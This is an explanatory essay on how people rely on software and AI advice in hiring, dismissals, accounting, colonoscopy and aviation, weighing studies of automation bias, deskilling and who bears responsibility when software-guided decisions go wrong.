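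Each group's figure in the table is the average for the group without AI plus that group's estimated difference from it, adjusted for the recruiters' characteristics. The confidence-weighted score runs from 1 to 10, and a correct decision scores higher when the recruiter is more confident in it.

| Help received | Correct decisions | Confidence-weighted score | Seconds per application | Followed the AI |
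|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 | – |
| 75% AI | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 | 53% |
| 85% AI | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 | 74% |
| Perfect AI | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 | 85% |

Recruiters with the weaker AI scored slightly higher than those with the stronger one. They made correct decisions one percentage point more often, a gap that could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The difference was borderline significant only on the confidence-weighted score (p = 0.06 or 0.05, depending on which characteristics Dell'Acqua adjusted for).

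Popular accounts often make the result more dramatic. Ethan Mollick writes in *Co-Intelligence* that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI "or no AI at all". But both groups scored higher than recruiters without AI, although only the gain with the weaker AI was statistically significant. *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, an article from Harvard's HBS AI Institute, where Dell'Acqua worked, calls the results "clear and striking" and reports that recruiters with better AI moved faster. They were faster than the group with the weaker AI, but not significantly faster than recruiters with no AI.

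Recruiters with the good software spent about as long on each application as people working alone. The difference was only 1.4 seconds and could be chance, so they don't seem to have "fallen asleep" in the sense of carelessly rushing through applications. Recruiters with the weaker AI took about ten seconds longer than anyone else, and its mediocre advice seems to have given them something extra to check. The number of times recruiters clicked to open parts of an application, Dell'Acqua's other measure of effort, did not differ significantly between any of the groups.

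The experiment also provides little evidence about decline over time. Dell'Acqua compared the first 16 scored applications with the last 16 and found almost no change in how much each AI improved accuracy. The weaker AI's benefit went from 3.3 to 3.1 percentage points, and the stronger AI's from 1.9 to 2.5. The extra time recruiters spent with the weaker AI fell from about 12 seconds to 8, but they may have become quicker at the task. The experiment therefore found that recruiters made less effort with the better of two imperfect AIs, but not that they became less vigilant as the work went on. It lasted an hour, which is too short to show what happens to a manager in the second year of Monday lists.

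Dell'Acqua reports that the weaker AI mostly helped recruiters who described themselves as experienced, raising their accuracy by 3.1 points, compared with 0.4 for the less experienced. The perfect AI helped the less experienced recruiters more, raising their accuracy by 17 points, compared with 11 for the experienced. Dell'Acqua thinks experienced people are more inclined to use their own judgement, which helps when the advice is poor but hurts when it is excellent. This is plausible, but only 49 recruiters counted as less experienced, about 12 in each group, so the figures for them are very uncertain.

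### Would the software have done better alone?

The economist Jason Collins raises a more basic objection in *Human-AI collaboration* (2024). He points out that recruiters working with the 85% accurate AI were right 74% of the time, so they would have done better to accept all its recommendations. Those with the 75% accurate AI did no better than it would have done alone, so on average their changes didn't improve accuracy. Collins thinks the recruiters intervened too much, and that employers should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one.

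The results from the group with the perfect AI support this. Dell'Acqua had told the group that the AI was almost never wrong, but they still overruled it about 15% of the time, and each time they were wrong.

The published averages also allow a rough reconstruction of the recruiters' decisions with the 85% AI. In 100 applications, the AI made about 85 right recommendations and 15 wrong ones. The recruiters agreed with it about 74 times and were right about 74 times, so they must have overruled roughly eight of the 15 wrong recommendations and 18 of the 85 right ones. They were still paying attention, since they caught about half of the AI's mistakes, but overruling it made them less accurate overall because they rejected more right recommendations than wrong ones.

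The same calculation for the 75%-accurate AI implies that recruiters caught about 24 of every 25 mistakes, which is harder to believe because they scored around 72% without help. Dell'Acqua may have required more than a matching yes or no to count a recruiter as "following" the AI, so both calculations are only rough guides.

Collins also doubts that the difference in the software's accuracy caused the difference in the recruiters' behaviour. Dell'Acqua's instructions said that the stronger AI performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", and that the company was "very pleased" with it. They said that the weaker one performed "well" and made "some mistakes", and that the company was "pleased" with it. Any of these phrases could have affected how much the recruiters trusted the software. Collins suspects that the percentages had no effect, since people rarely react differently to 75% and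 85%, and he would like someone to repeat the experiment with the phrases mixed. If the wording caused the difference, an employer could keep the better software and describe it more modestly. He expects the differences in the recruiters' time and effort to hold up better than the difference in their accuracy.

The recruiters probably learned little from the practice round about how accurate their AI was. In eight applications, the weaker AI would make two mistakes on average and the stronger one about one, which is too small a difference to tell them apart reliably. The recruiters therefore had to rely mostly on the description.

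Collins is right about this task, but it was unusually favourable to software. The recruiters judged a single measurable ability from a short file, and engineers had built the AIs from the same survey data. The recruiters had no equivalent of the pet food, a fact that only a person could discover. How often managers have such knowledge, and whether they use it well, is a question for the wider comparison between human and statistical judgement. Still, the experiment is poor evidence for the possibility, raised by Dell'Acqua, that an employer should choose worse software to keep its staff alert. In 1983, Bainbridge had already warned against the similar idea of deliberately making a computer fail more often, because the operator would stop trusting it.

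### When the recommendation is biased

Software can repeatedly make the same kind of mistake against the same people, and an average accuracy score doesn't show this because it counts every mistake equally. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested whether people reviewing job applications would correct software that favoured one racial group.

The researchers recruited paid participants through Prolific, an online research platform, and analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 of them. For each decision, the participant read a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified men, two of them white and two either Black, Asian or Hispanic. Their names and their memberships of student and ethnic associations signalled their race. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified and was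 included as an attention check. An attentive participant therefore had to choose two men from one group and one from the other.

Participants made their first choice without AI. They then saw balanced, moderately biased and completely one-sided recommendations, in random order. Wilson and colleagues simulated these recommendations. To set the moderate level of bias, they ran résumés through three language models and copied the average preference for white candidates, then reversed it for some participants. They invented the one-sided recommendations as extremes, endorsing both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

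The next table gives the estimated chance that a participant chose more white than non-white candidates.

| Software's recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favoured white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Favoured only white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately favoured non-white candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Favoured only non-white candidates | 9% | 14% |

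Participants showed no significant preference for either group when they had no AI advice or when the advice was balanced. When the advice was moderately biased, Wilson and colleagues found no significant difference between participants' choices and the software's. Participants measurably resisted only the one-sided recommendations, and they still followed those between 85% and 91% of the time.

The title of Norton (2026), *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*, is misleading. The participants were members of the public, not working recruiters with a reputation or a legal duty to consider. Many had some experience of hiring, but it made no detectable difference. The 90% figure also applies only to the most extreme recommendations. The University of Washington's own announcement, *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), has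 a more accurate title.

The participants may not have done anything unreasonable. Wilson and colleagues deliberately made the four suitable candidates equally good. Participants who could not separate them still had to leave one out, and following the software was as sensible as choosing at random. Nothing in the résumés contradicted the software, so this was not automation bias in the strict sense. The only warning was the racial pattern of the recommendations, and each participant saw the one-sided version just once.

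This makes the experiment a better model of close decisions than of obvious mistakes. Close decisions are common in a layoff, where a manager may have to choose among several people who all do the job well. If the software is slightly biased and the manager uses it to break ties, every choice looks defensible but the bias still affects the result. To detect it, someone would have to compare outcomes across many people rather than review one person's file. Such a comparison could settle whether Meta's layoffs fell more heavily on staff who had taken leave.

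Participants' opinions of the software did not reliably predict how much it influenced them. For high-status jobs, those who rated the recommendations as poor were still about 45% less likely to favour white candidates when the software endorsed only non-white ones. Participants who said that the recommendations had not been important to them changed their choices by about 4% when one-sided advice matched common stereotypes about race and status, and by about 49% when it contradicted them. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people resist a bias when they recognise it.

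If that is right, people may check mainly for the mistakes they have already heard about. Managers warned about race and sex bias might watch for both, but few would think to check whether a ranking penalises whoever works in the heaviest aisle.

The researchers excluded the 345 decisions, 15% of the total, in which a participant chose the unqualified candidate. The software never recommended that candidate, so these participants had apparently read neither the résumés nor the advice with much care. The published results therefore cover the more attentive decisions, made by people who had read enough to reject an unsuitable candidate but still followed the software's recommendation among the rest.

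### Evidence from other kinds of review

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, looked for the same loss of effort in a different task and found a much smaller problem. Their participants judged whether statements were true or false, and sometimes saw an AI's estimate of how likely a statement was to be true. In the August 2026 version, they report that people put in less effort when the AI was confident, but the effect was too weak to cancel the benefit of the information. More precise advice led to better decisions. They contrast this with Dell'Acqua's result.

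The participants' larger mistake was to rely too little on the AI. When it was confident, they would have been right more often if they had agreed with it. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this mainly to overconfidence, since people gave the AI about as much weight as it deserved but gave their own impressions too much. The experiment used GPT-4o, which was an old model by 2026. The researchers estimate that with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, even the best division of work between people and software would hardly beat the software alone. As in Dell'Acqua's experiment, the participants had no special knowledge of the cases, so the results are weak evidence about a manager who knows the worker.

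Evidence from legal review is more encouraging about checking. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports that reviewers followed some of an AI assistant's wrong recommendations but caught most of them. They were checking whether cases met the requirements for a default judgment, which is a court's decision against someone who never answered the claim. The study counted over-reliance only where a reviewer with AI accepted a wrong recommendation and a reviewer without AI got the same point right. This excludes mistakes that people also make without AI. The gains from following correct recommendations were larger than the losses from following wrong ones.

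The kind of task may explain part of the difference from Wilson and colleagues' results. A reviewer who doubts a recommendation about a legal requirement can look for the evidence in the file, whereas participants choosing among four equally good candidates had no such evidence to look for. Dismissals involve both kinds of question. Grant can check whether Ruth's scanner recorded 82 items an hour, but he has to judge whether she deserves to lose her job for it.

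*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of recruiting at the job site Jobindex, cites an experiment by Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux in which recruiters trusted recommendations from human experts more than those from AI. But software can still sway people who don't trust it, as it did the participants who thought little of its advice. At Jobindex, recruiters assess the software's recommendations and add candidates from their own searches, which gives them a reason to look beyond the list. Grant has no such reason when he only has to approve or reject 20 names.

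*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, recommends experiments that compare people who work alone, people who see only a prediction, and people who see a prediction with reasons linked to evidence. The reasons could matter a lot for dismissals, because the software may draft the letter as well as name the employee. A reason gives the manager something to check, but it can also make a wrong recommendation more convincing. Ruth's letter might state that she averaged 82 items an hour while her colleagues averaged 100. Grant could confirm both numbers and sign without learning what she had been lifting.

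## Do people lose the ability to judge when they stop practising it?

The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment worked for an hour, which is long enough to stop paying attention but too short to forget how to read a job application. A manager who has only stopped checking could start again if he had a reason, but one who has lost the ability to judge could study every name on the list and still miss the mistakes.

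### Forgetting, never learning and splitting up the job

Grant, the invented warehouse manager, assessed pickers for years before the Monday list arrived. If he can no longer tell a slow worker from one with a heavy aisle, he has lost a skill. To show this, a researcher would have to test him before the list arrived and again some years later without it, on equally difficult cases. The researcher would also need to test managers who never received a list, because judgement can change for other reasons, such as a heavier workload.

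Grant's successor, who has only ever worked with the list, may never acquire the skill. *Ontological deskilling* (2026), a paper on medical expertise, reports a similar concern that trainees lose chances to repeat a task, be corrected and consolidate what they have learned. To detect the problem, researchers would need to compare the successor with new managers who trained without a list. Testing her twice would not reveal it, because she might improve a little each year and still end up far below Grant's former level.

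An employer can also deliberately reduce the skill a job requires. The American Marxist Harry Braverman described this in 1974 as a way for managers to save money and gain control by moving work from skilled people to cheaper ones. In the warehouse, head office could replace Grant with a clerk on half the pay who only approves letters. Grant might be as good a judge as ever in his next job, so testing his ability would not reveal the change. The evidence would be in pay, job descriptions and hiring requirements. Many writers use "deskilling" for both this and the unplanned loss of skill, but *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) calls the unplanned loss "skill erosion" to distinguish it from Braverman's deliberate strategy.

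Researchers have to measure people's performance with the software switched off to detect forgetting or a failure to learn. Suppose Grant used to judge 80% of cases correctly and now manages only 70%, while the list is right 90% of the time. If he approves everything on it, his employer's records will show correct decisions rising from 80% to 90% while his own judgement got worse.

Even testing people without their software can mislead, because the result depends on effort as well as ability. Someone who normally has help may try less hard on a day without it, then perform normally again within a week. That person hasn't lost the skill, although the poor decisions they made that day do just as much harm to the people affected.

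### The accountants who had to relearn their work

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied an accounting firm in northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees. They went there in 2016 to ask about automation in general, and learned by chance that some of the accountants were struggling with work that software had done for years. They held 25 interviews with 16 people, 13 of them at the firm.

The work was accounting for fixed assets, such as buildings, vehicles and machinery. These lose value over time, so accountants spread their cost over several years as depreciation. In this country, the amount a company deducts in its accounts can differ from the amount it deducts for tax. Someone has to track the difference for every asset, because small mismatches build up over the years and become hard to trace. The law gives little practical guidance, so accountants learn mostly by doing it.

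In 2008 the firm bought specialised software for this. Accountants entered each asset's price and a depreciation method. The software calculated the depreciation, matched the two sets of figures and produced a report laid out like the official tax form. Its makers updated it when the law changed. It also supplied answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask, and one accountant recalled copying them into her replies. A help function explained each calculation, but the accountants rarely used it.

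In 2015 the firm's managers replaced several systems with one general system to simplify their technology. The new system had no special functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets. The one employee whose job included keeping up with the rules was unhappy with the decision and soon left. Some months later, clients and the tax office began asking why balance sheets did not match. Nobody had been recording the differences between the two kinds of depreciation, because the old software had done it automatically and some of the accountants had not known it needed doing. The firm had to hire the old software's makers to correct the figures. When the head of the unit asked an accountant where certain numbers in a tax report came from, the accountant said they came from the software's report.

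Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss as a loop. The work was tedious, and accountants could make it easier by mastering it, which took years, or by handing it to the software, which helped at once. They handed it over, nothing went wrong, and they became complacent. They then paid less attention to three parts of the work, shown here with how the same change might look in the warehouse.

| Part of the work | What the accountants stopped doing | What Grant might stop doing |
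|---|---|---|
| Activity awareness | Following how the software reached its figures | Following how the program ranks pickers |
| Competence maintenance | Keeping up with changes in tax law | Keeping up with what each aisle demands |
| Output assessment | Checking reports before sending them to the tax office | Checking names before approving the letters |

The employees lost skill as they paid less attention. Doing the work by hand would have become harder, which made the software even more attractive. The managers were in a similar loop. The software saved time and produced no visible errors, so they saw no reason to require outside training for anyone but the one designated employee.

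The firm did recover. The accountants studied the law, worked backwards from the old software's spreadsheets and wrote manuals for one another, and the managers made training compulsory. By mid-2017, about two years after the switch, the accountants' skills were clearly improving.

### How much the accounting case proves

*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, an earlier conference paper by Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018), describes the same firm, so it is not a second example. It uses the same pseudonym for the company, draws on the same interviews from November 2016 and quotes some of the same remarks. The firm had used the software for seven years according to this paper, but for "over a decade" according to the later one.

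The earlier paper also reports that one of the accountants had never handled fixed assets before the software arrived, so she had no manual skill to forget. The later paper counts only four employees with first-hand experience of skill erosion, and she appears to be one of them. The case therefore includes both forgetting and never learning.

Nobody tested the accountants before 2008, so the evidence of decline comes from their memories. They also wanted the software back, which gave them a reason to stress how much they had needed it. But accountants have little to gain from admitting that they can't do their job, and clients and the tax office independently noticed errors after the software was gone. Those errors alone don't prove that skill had fallen, because Rinta-Kahila and colleagues mention that errors in the reports were frequent before the software arrived. The best evidence that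 the accountants lost skill is that some no longer knew which steps the work involved.

The way the firm chose the new system may be partly to blame. One accountant said the planners had left out a "luxury feature" without realising that it recorded the depreciation differences. Better planning would have prevented the most serious error. But the accountants couldn't warn the planners about a step they didn't know existed, so the lost knowledge also made the planning worse.

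The loop is a plausible reading of the interviews, but nobody has tested it. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues showed it to four people at two other accounting firms, who found it convincing, but this only shows that it makes sense to people in the trade. The software seems to have been very accurate throughout, so improvements in it probably don't explain why the accountants came to rely on it more. But they may have been learning how reliable it was, which people can do without losing any skill.

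The accounting manager still considered the software highly beneficial and thought complacency had caught the team off guard, according to Rinta-Kahila's later article for general readers, *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* The article notes that the software followed fixed rules and did not use AI. In the 2018 paper, the manager said profit margins in outsourced accounting were so thin that "automation is the way to go".

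This is a reasonable position. The firm had seven or more years of faster and more accurate work, then about two difficult years that it might have avoided by keeping the software or training more than one person. If it had kept the software, the lost skill might never have caused a problem, but that depends on the software staying accurate and on someone noticing if it didn't. The tax office and the clients did some of that checking for the accountants.

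### The fall in detection at four Polish clinics

The strongest measurements come from medicine. In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist uses a camera on a flexible tube to look for adenomas, which are bowel growths that can turn into cancer, and removes them. The adenoma detection rate is the percentage of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one, and a higher rate is associated with better cancer prevention. AI tools now mark suspicious growths on the screen as the camera moves.

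In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues examined records from four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. After that, the tool was on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the tool arrived, leaving out the first 100 procedures at each centre after its arrival. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of nearly 28 years of experience.

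Doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%) before the AI tool was introduced, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards on days without AI. The fall of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points), and it remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

Something other than AI may have caused it, because the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the tool. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The doctors may also have been working faster, but the researchers had no data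 on how long each inspection took. They also did not know why more than a third of the patients were having a colonoscopy.

The colonoscopies done with AI add to the doubt. In the second period, doctors using the tool found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% without it a few months earlier. If their skill had fallen, the tool was making up for only part of the loss. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, detection rates would fall both with and without AI, and the doctors might be as good as before. Budzyń and colleagues prefer the first explanation. They suggest that some trials of AI in colonoscopy may have exaggerated its benefits, because using it on other days had already made the doctors worse at working without it.

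The fall was also uneven between male and female doctors, whose results Budzyń and colleagues reported separately. The rate for the 14 men fell by 2.9 points, which could be chance, while the rate for the five women fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. If all the doctors had kept their earlier rates, they would have found adenomas in about 40 more of the later colonoscopies, about 26 of them by the women. The women's first rate was unusually high, so some of their drop may be a return to their usual rate. Still, most of the doctors got worse and only four improved.

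Three months is a very short time to forget something practised for 28 years. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it, which are changes in effort and attention more than in ability. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less when a detection tool was on, which fits the idea that people wait for the marker to appear instead of searching. But the experiment measured this effect while the tool was on, so it does not show that the habit persists once the tool is off.

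In a letter to the journal under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a kinder interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably does part of a task, people practise that part less and turn their attention to other things, such as examining more of the bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. They think this is dangerous only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills it would need without the tool, and they suggest regular practice with the AI off. The idea is sensible, but the Polish data do not show that the doctors improved at anything else. In a published reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described the study as a way to generate hypotheses and called for proper trials.

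### What happened in Norway when the AI was taken away

A Norwegian trial, published in June 2026 as *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed doctors for longer. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues recruited 13 endoscopists at three outpatient clinics. Each worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. Six were experienced, having done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The trial covered 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025.

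Pedersen and colleagues used a slightly different measure from the Polish one. They counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp (any growth on the bowel wall) of 5 millimetres or more. The doctors estimated the size themselves, so the count didn't require laboratory results.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
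| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. After the researchers removed it, neither group differed significantly from where it had started. The less experienced group's apparent gain, from 31.9% to 36.3%, almost disappeared when Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for which doctor did each colonoscopy. The three doctors with the lowest rates at the start did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each in the last phase, so they pulled the group's average down less. Three of the experienced doctors found fewer polyps than at the start, and three found more.

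This trial is better evidence than the Polish study in some ways, because Pedersen and colleagues planned it in advance and measured the same people three times. It still had no comparison group. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the final rate runs from about 23% to 31%. A fall as steep as the one in Poland would have taken them to about 22%, just outside that range, so the trial is narrowly evidence against a lasting loss of that size, but it does not rule out a loss half that size.

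The experienced doctors may also have had little reason to lose skill. AI did not improve their results, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been reluctant to use it effectively. If they mostly ignored the markers, they never stopped practising. The less experienced doctors benefited from AI, but they were still learning. On average they reached the last phase nearly two years after their first colonoscopy in the trial, so improvement from ordinary practice could have hidden some loss of skill. The trial had no comparison group of similar trainees who never used AI, so it can't show whether these doctors would have become better without it.

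The two studies' results differ, but they don't contradict each other, because the studies measured different situations. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary and disappear after people stop using the tool. If so, the Polish doctors had become dependent on help more than they had forgotten how to search. Alternatively, the change in patients may have caused most of the Polish fall, and there may have been no loss to recover from. Researchers would need a trial with a comparison group to tell these explanations apart.

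Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which found that doctors' detection without AI did not decline after an AI tool came into use. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas seemed to improve faster. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls it "a reassuring signal". However, doctors may improve over three years for many reasons.

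*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review published in October, treats the fall reported in Poland as a "signal" that needs confirmation, which is fair. But it reports finding only one direct study of skill after exposure to AI. It omits the Norwegian trial, which found no lasting loss and had come out before the review's searches.

### Which skills pilots kept

Airline pilots had this problem long before doctors did, because autopilots took over much of the flying decades ago. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots with different amounts of automation switched off. Werfelman reports in *Use It or Lose It* (2015) that the pilots could still read their instruments and control the aircraft well, even if they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping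 track of the aircraft's position without a map display.

With all the automation off, the crew had to keep track in their heads of where they were and where they should be going. Casner told Inside Science that this was "flat-out intellectual work" and the part that worried the researchers. The study did not follow the same pilots over the years as they came to rely on automation, so it cannot show how much skill each had lost. It does suggest that skills fade unevenly, and that a pilot who still handles the controls well may not realise that other skills have faded.

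Dismissing someone has its own routine parts, such as reading a productivity report and running a meeting. It also requires a mental picture of who works where, what their jobs demand and what might explain a bad month. If the comparison with pilots holds, Grant could keep running the meetings smoothly for years while gradually losing that picture.

### What this means for decisions about staff

None of these studies measured managers' judgement about dismissals before and after automation, so the claim that managers lose this skill rests on comparisons with other kinds of work. Recruiters' own reports of losing skill can't settle the question either, because people may not notice the loss, as with the accountants who discovered theirs only after their software was gone.

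Managers would probably find it harder than accountants or doctors to notice that their judgement had declined. A laboratory can tell an endoscopist within days whether a growth was an adenoma, and a second examination can reveal one that the first doctor missed. If Grant dismisses Ruth, he will never learn how she would have done after a move to a lighter aisle. If he keeps a poor worker, he may find out after some months, but by then a new shift pattern or supervisor could explain the poor performance.

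Managers also make too few decisions for a decline to be easily detected. Suppose Grant's unaided judgement fell from 80% correct to 74%, the same six-point drop as in Poland. To have an 80% chance of detecting this with a standard statistical test, a researcher would need about 770 decisions from before the drop and 770 from after, each with a known right answer. At 40 cases a year, Grant would take more than 38 years to make that many decisions. An employer could pool many managers' decisions or give them all the same test cases. Someone would still have to establish the right answers, though, and people often disagree about who deserved to be dismissed.

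An employer could also mistake lost information for lost skill. Once Grant no longer hears about the pet food, his decisions get worse immediately, but his ability may be unchanged, and one walk to the aisles could give him the information he needs. A manager who has never worked without the list is more like the accountant who had never learned to handle fixed assets by hand. She may not know that she should ask about the aisle.

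Grant may also have had less skill to lose than the Polish doctors, who began with a detection rate that researchers could measure and that mattered for their patients. Nobody has a comparable figure for Grant, and if his dismissals were little better than guesses, years of approving lists could not have made them much worse. How much judgement managers can lose therefore depends partly on how well they judged people before software arrived.

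If managers did lose a real skill, they might find it harder to recover than the accountants did. The accountants could study tax law and work backwards from years of reports that the tax office had accepted. Grant would have a file of his own past dismissals, with no record of which ones had been mistakes.

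## Who is responsible when the software chose?

Suppose Ruth, the invented warehouse picker, proves that her dismissal was a mistake. Her colleagues blame Grant because he signed the letter. Grant feels that the program decided. The person who ought to answer for it may be someone at head office who set the cutoff and left Grant too little time to check the names. Who is answerable, whom others blame and who feels responsible are separate questions that can have different answers. Philosophers have mostly argued about who is answerable, while psychologists and economists have run experiments on blame and on how people behave when a machine acts for them.

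### The responsibility gap

In 2004 Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines can do harm for which nobody can fairly answer. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose among suitable alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody meets these conditions. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so the operator answers for normal use and the manufacturer answers for defects.
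3. A learning machine changes its behaviour in response to what it meets in use, so its makers cannot predict everything it will do.
4. The operator cannot predict it either, and often cannot supervise it, because it works too fast or has information the operator lacks.
5. When such a machine does harm, there may therefore be nobody with enough knowledge and control to be responsible.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses an expensive meeting. The lift learns by trial and error, so it has to make some mistakes, and the manufacturer could not have predicted this one. Matthias thought that society could not do without such machines and would have to find a new way of dealing with the gap in responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's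 *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes him as arguing that the less people can control a technology, the less we can reasonably hold them responsible for it.

This argument doesn't apply to much of the software that employers use for dismissals. A ranking by items per hour is a fixed rule that anyone can inspect, and so was the chain of orders that locked Ibrahim Diallo out of his office. Matthias accepts that programmers are responsible for the errors of a conventional program, which they can find and correct. An employer can stop even a learning system from changing, and test it on past cases before relying on it.

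The main reply to Matthias is that somebody chose to use the machine. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a report for the Council of Europe, points out that whenever an AI system makes decisions, an organisation has decided to give it that task. On this view, an employer answers for its software as it would for any other tool. A shop that overcharges people because of a faulty scale owes them the difference, even if nobody there knew about the fault.

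Matthias partly anticipated this. He allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a risky lift without a proper warning, but adds that there may have been no safer system to choose. That is plausible for another of his examples, a vehicle on Mars, but much less so for dismissals, which employers handled for generations without software that learns. An employer usually adopts such software to save time or money, or to make better decisions, and could have chosen not to.

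### An HR officer with 240 names

Maya, a hypothetical HR officer, receives a list of 240 employees whom a machine-learning model has selected for dismissal. She has one eight-hour day to approve it, or two minutes for each name. For each employee, she sees a score, a job title and a generated one-sentence explanation. She approves the list, which includes Daniel, a laboratory technician. The model learned from data on office staff that people who send few messages tend to get poor ratings, and Daniel sends few because he works at a bench.

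She did not know why Daniel's score was low, and she could hardly have found out in two minutes. The engineers who built the model never saw this company's data. The head of personnel, who bought the model and set the deadline, had never heard of Daniel. Nobody knew that this dismissal was a mistake, so by Matthias's conditions there seems to be a gap in responsibility.

But the head of personnel could have known that some of the names would be wrong. If earlier tests had found that 5% of the model's selections were mistakes, the company should have expected about 12 mistakes in a list of 240. Matthias says that such a statistic does not help to settle responsibility, because it is no guarantee against a particular error. This seems to overlook that people often answer for risks they knowingly impose on others, even if they can't tell in advance who will be hurt. The company could also have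 easily learned about Daniel by giving his supervisor a chance to comment, so its lack of knowledge resulted from how it had arranged the work.

The reply establishes the company's responsibility more clearly than that of the people in it. Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that an organisation rarely makes all the important choices about an AI system itself, and that managers, lawyers and technical staff may each have had a part. Daniel would know where to direct his complaint, but he might not be able to name anyone who had behaved badly, because each person made a small and fairly reasonable contribution. Committees caused the same difficulty before anyone used software, although buying a model from outside adds more people to the chain.

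Maya's share of the responsibility depends on what information she had. If the list had said that Daniel was on sick leave, and she knew the model mishandled leave, two minutes would have been enough, and she would share the responsibility. She could also have told her employer that nobody can review 240 dismissals in a day. How much her failure to do so counts against her depends on whether she could have said it without losing her job.

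### When the nearest person takes the blame

Matthias worried that people would find nobody to hold responsible, while Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, worries that they will blame the wrong person. Elish's term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A person who had little control over an automated system becomes a moral crumple zone when they take the blame and the system keeps its reputation.

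Elish's oldest case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators made the accident worse by shutting off emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and managers had spent weeks putting off dealing with a pipe that kept clogging. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. Elish finds the same pattern in the crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to pilots who had mostly monitored automated flights. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus already knew about the problem with the sensors and had begun replacing them.

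Elish also describes a case in which the press blamed the computer rather than the operators. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. Patients' reports of pain were the technicians' only sign that anything was wrong. The public learned of the accidents nearly two years after the first one, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish concludes that misplaced blame is most likely right after a highly publicised accident, and that it also depends on what the operator could see and do.

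Maya's position is closer to that of the operators at Three Mile Island. She had a button marked "reject", so she looks like someone who could have prevented the mistake. If Daniel's case reached the newspapers, the company could truthfully say that a trained HR officer had approved every name, much as Meta told a court that its business leaders had made the selections. Matthias would probably say that Maya doesn't deserve blame, because she lacked knowledge and control. Elish could agree and still expect other people to blame Maya, since she is writing about who gets blamed rather than who deserves it.

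Elish chose her cases to illustrate an idea, so they can't show how common the pattern is. The operators and pilots also made mistakes, and it is hard to say how much blame they deserved. Most dismissals never make the news, which may spare the HR officer public blame, though the person who lost the job still knows whose name was on the letter.

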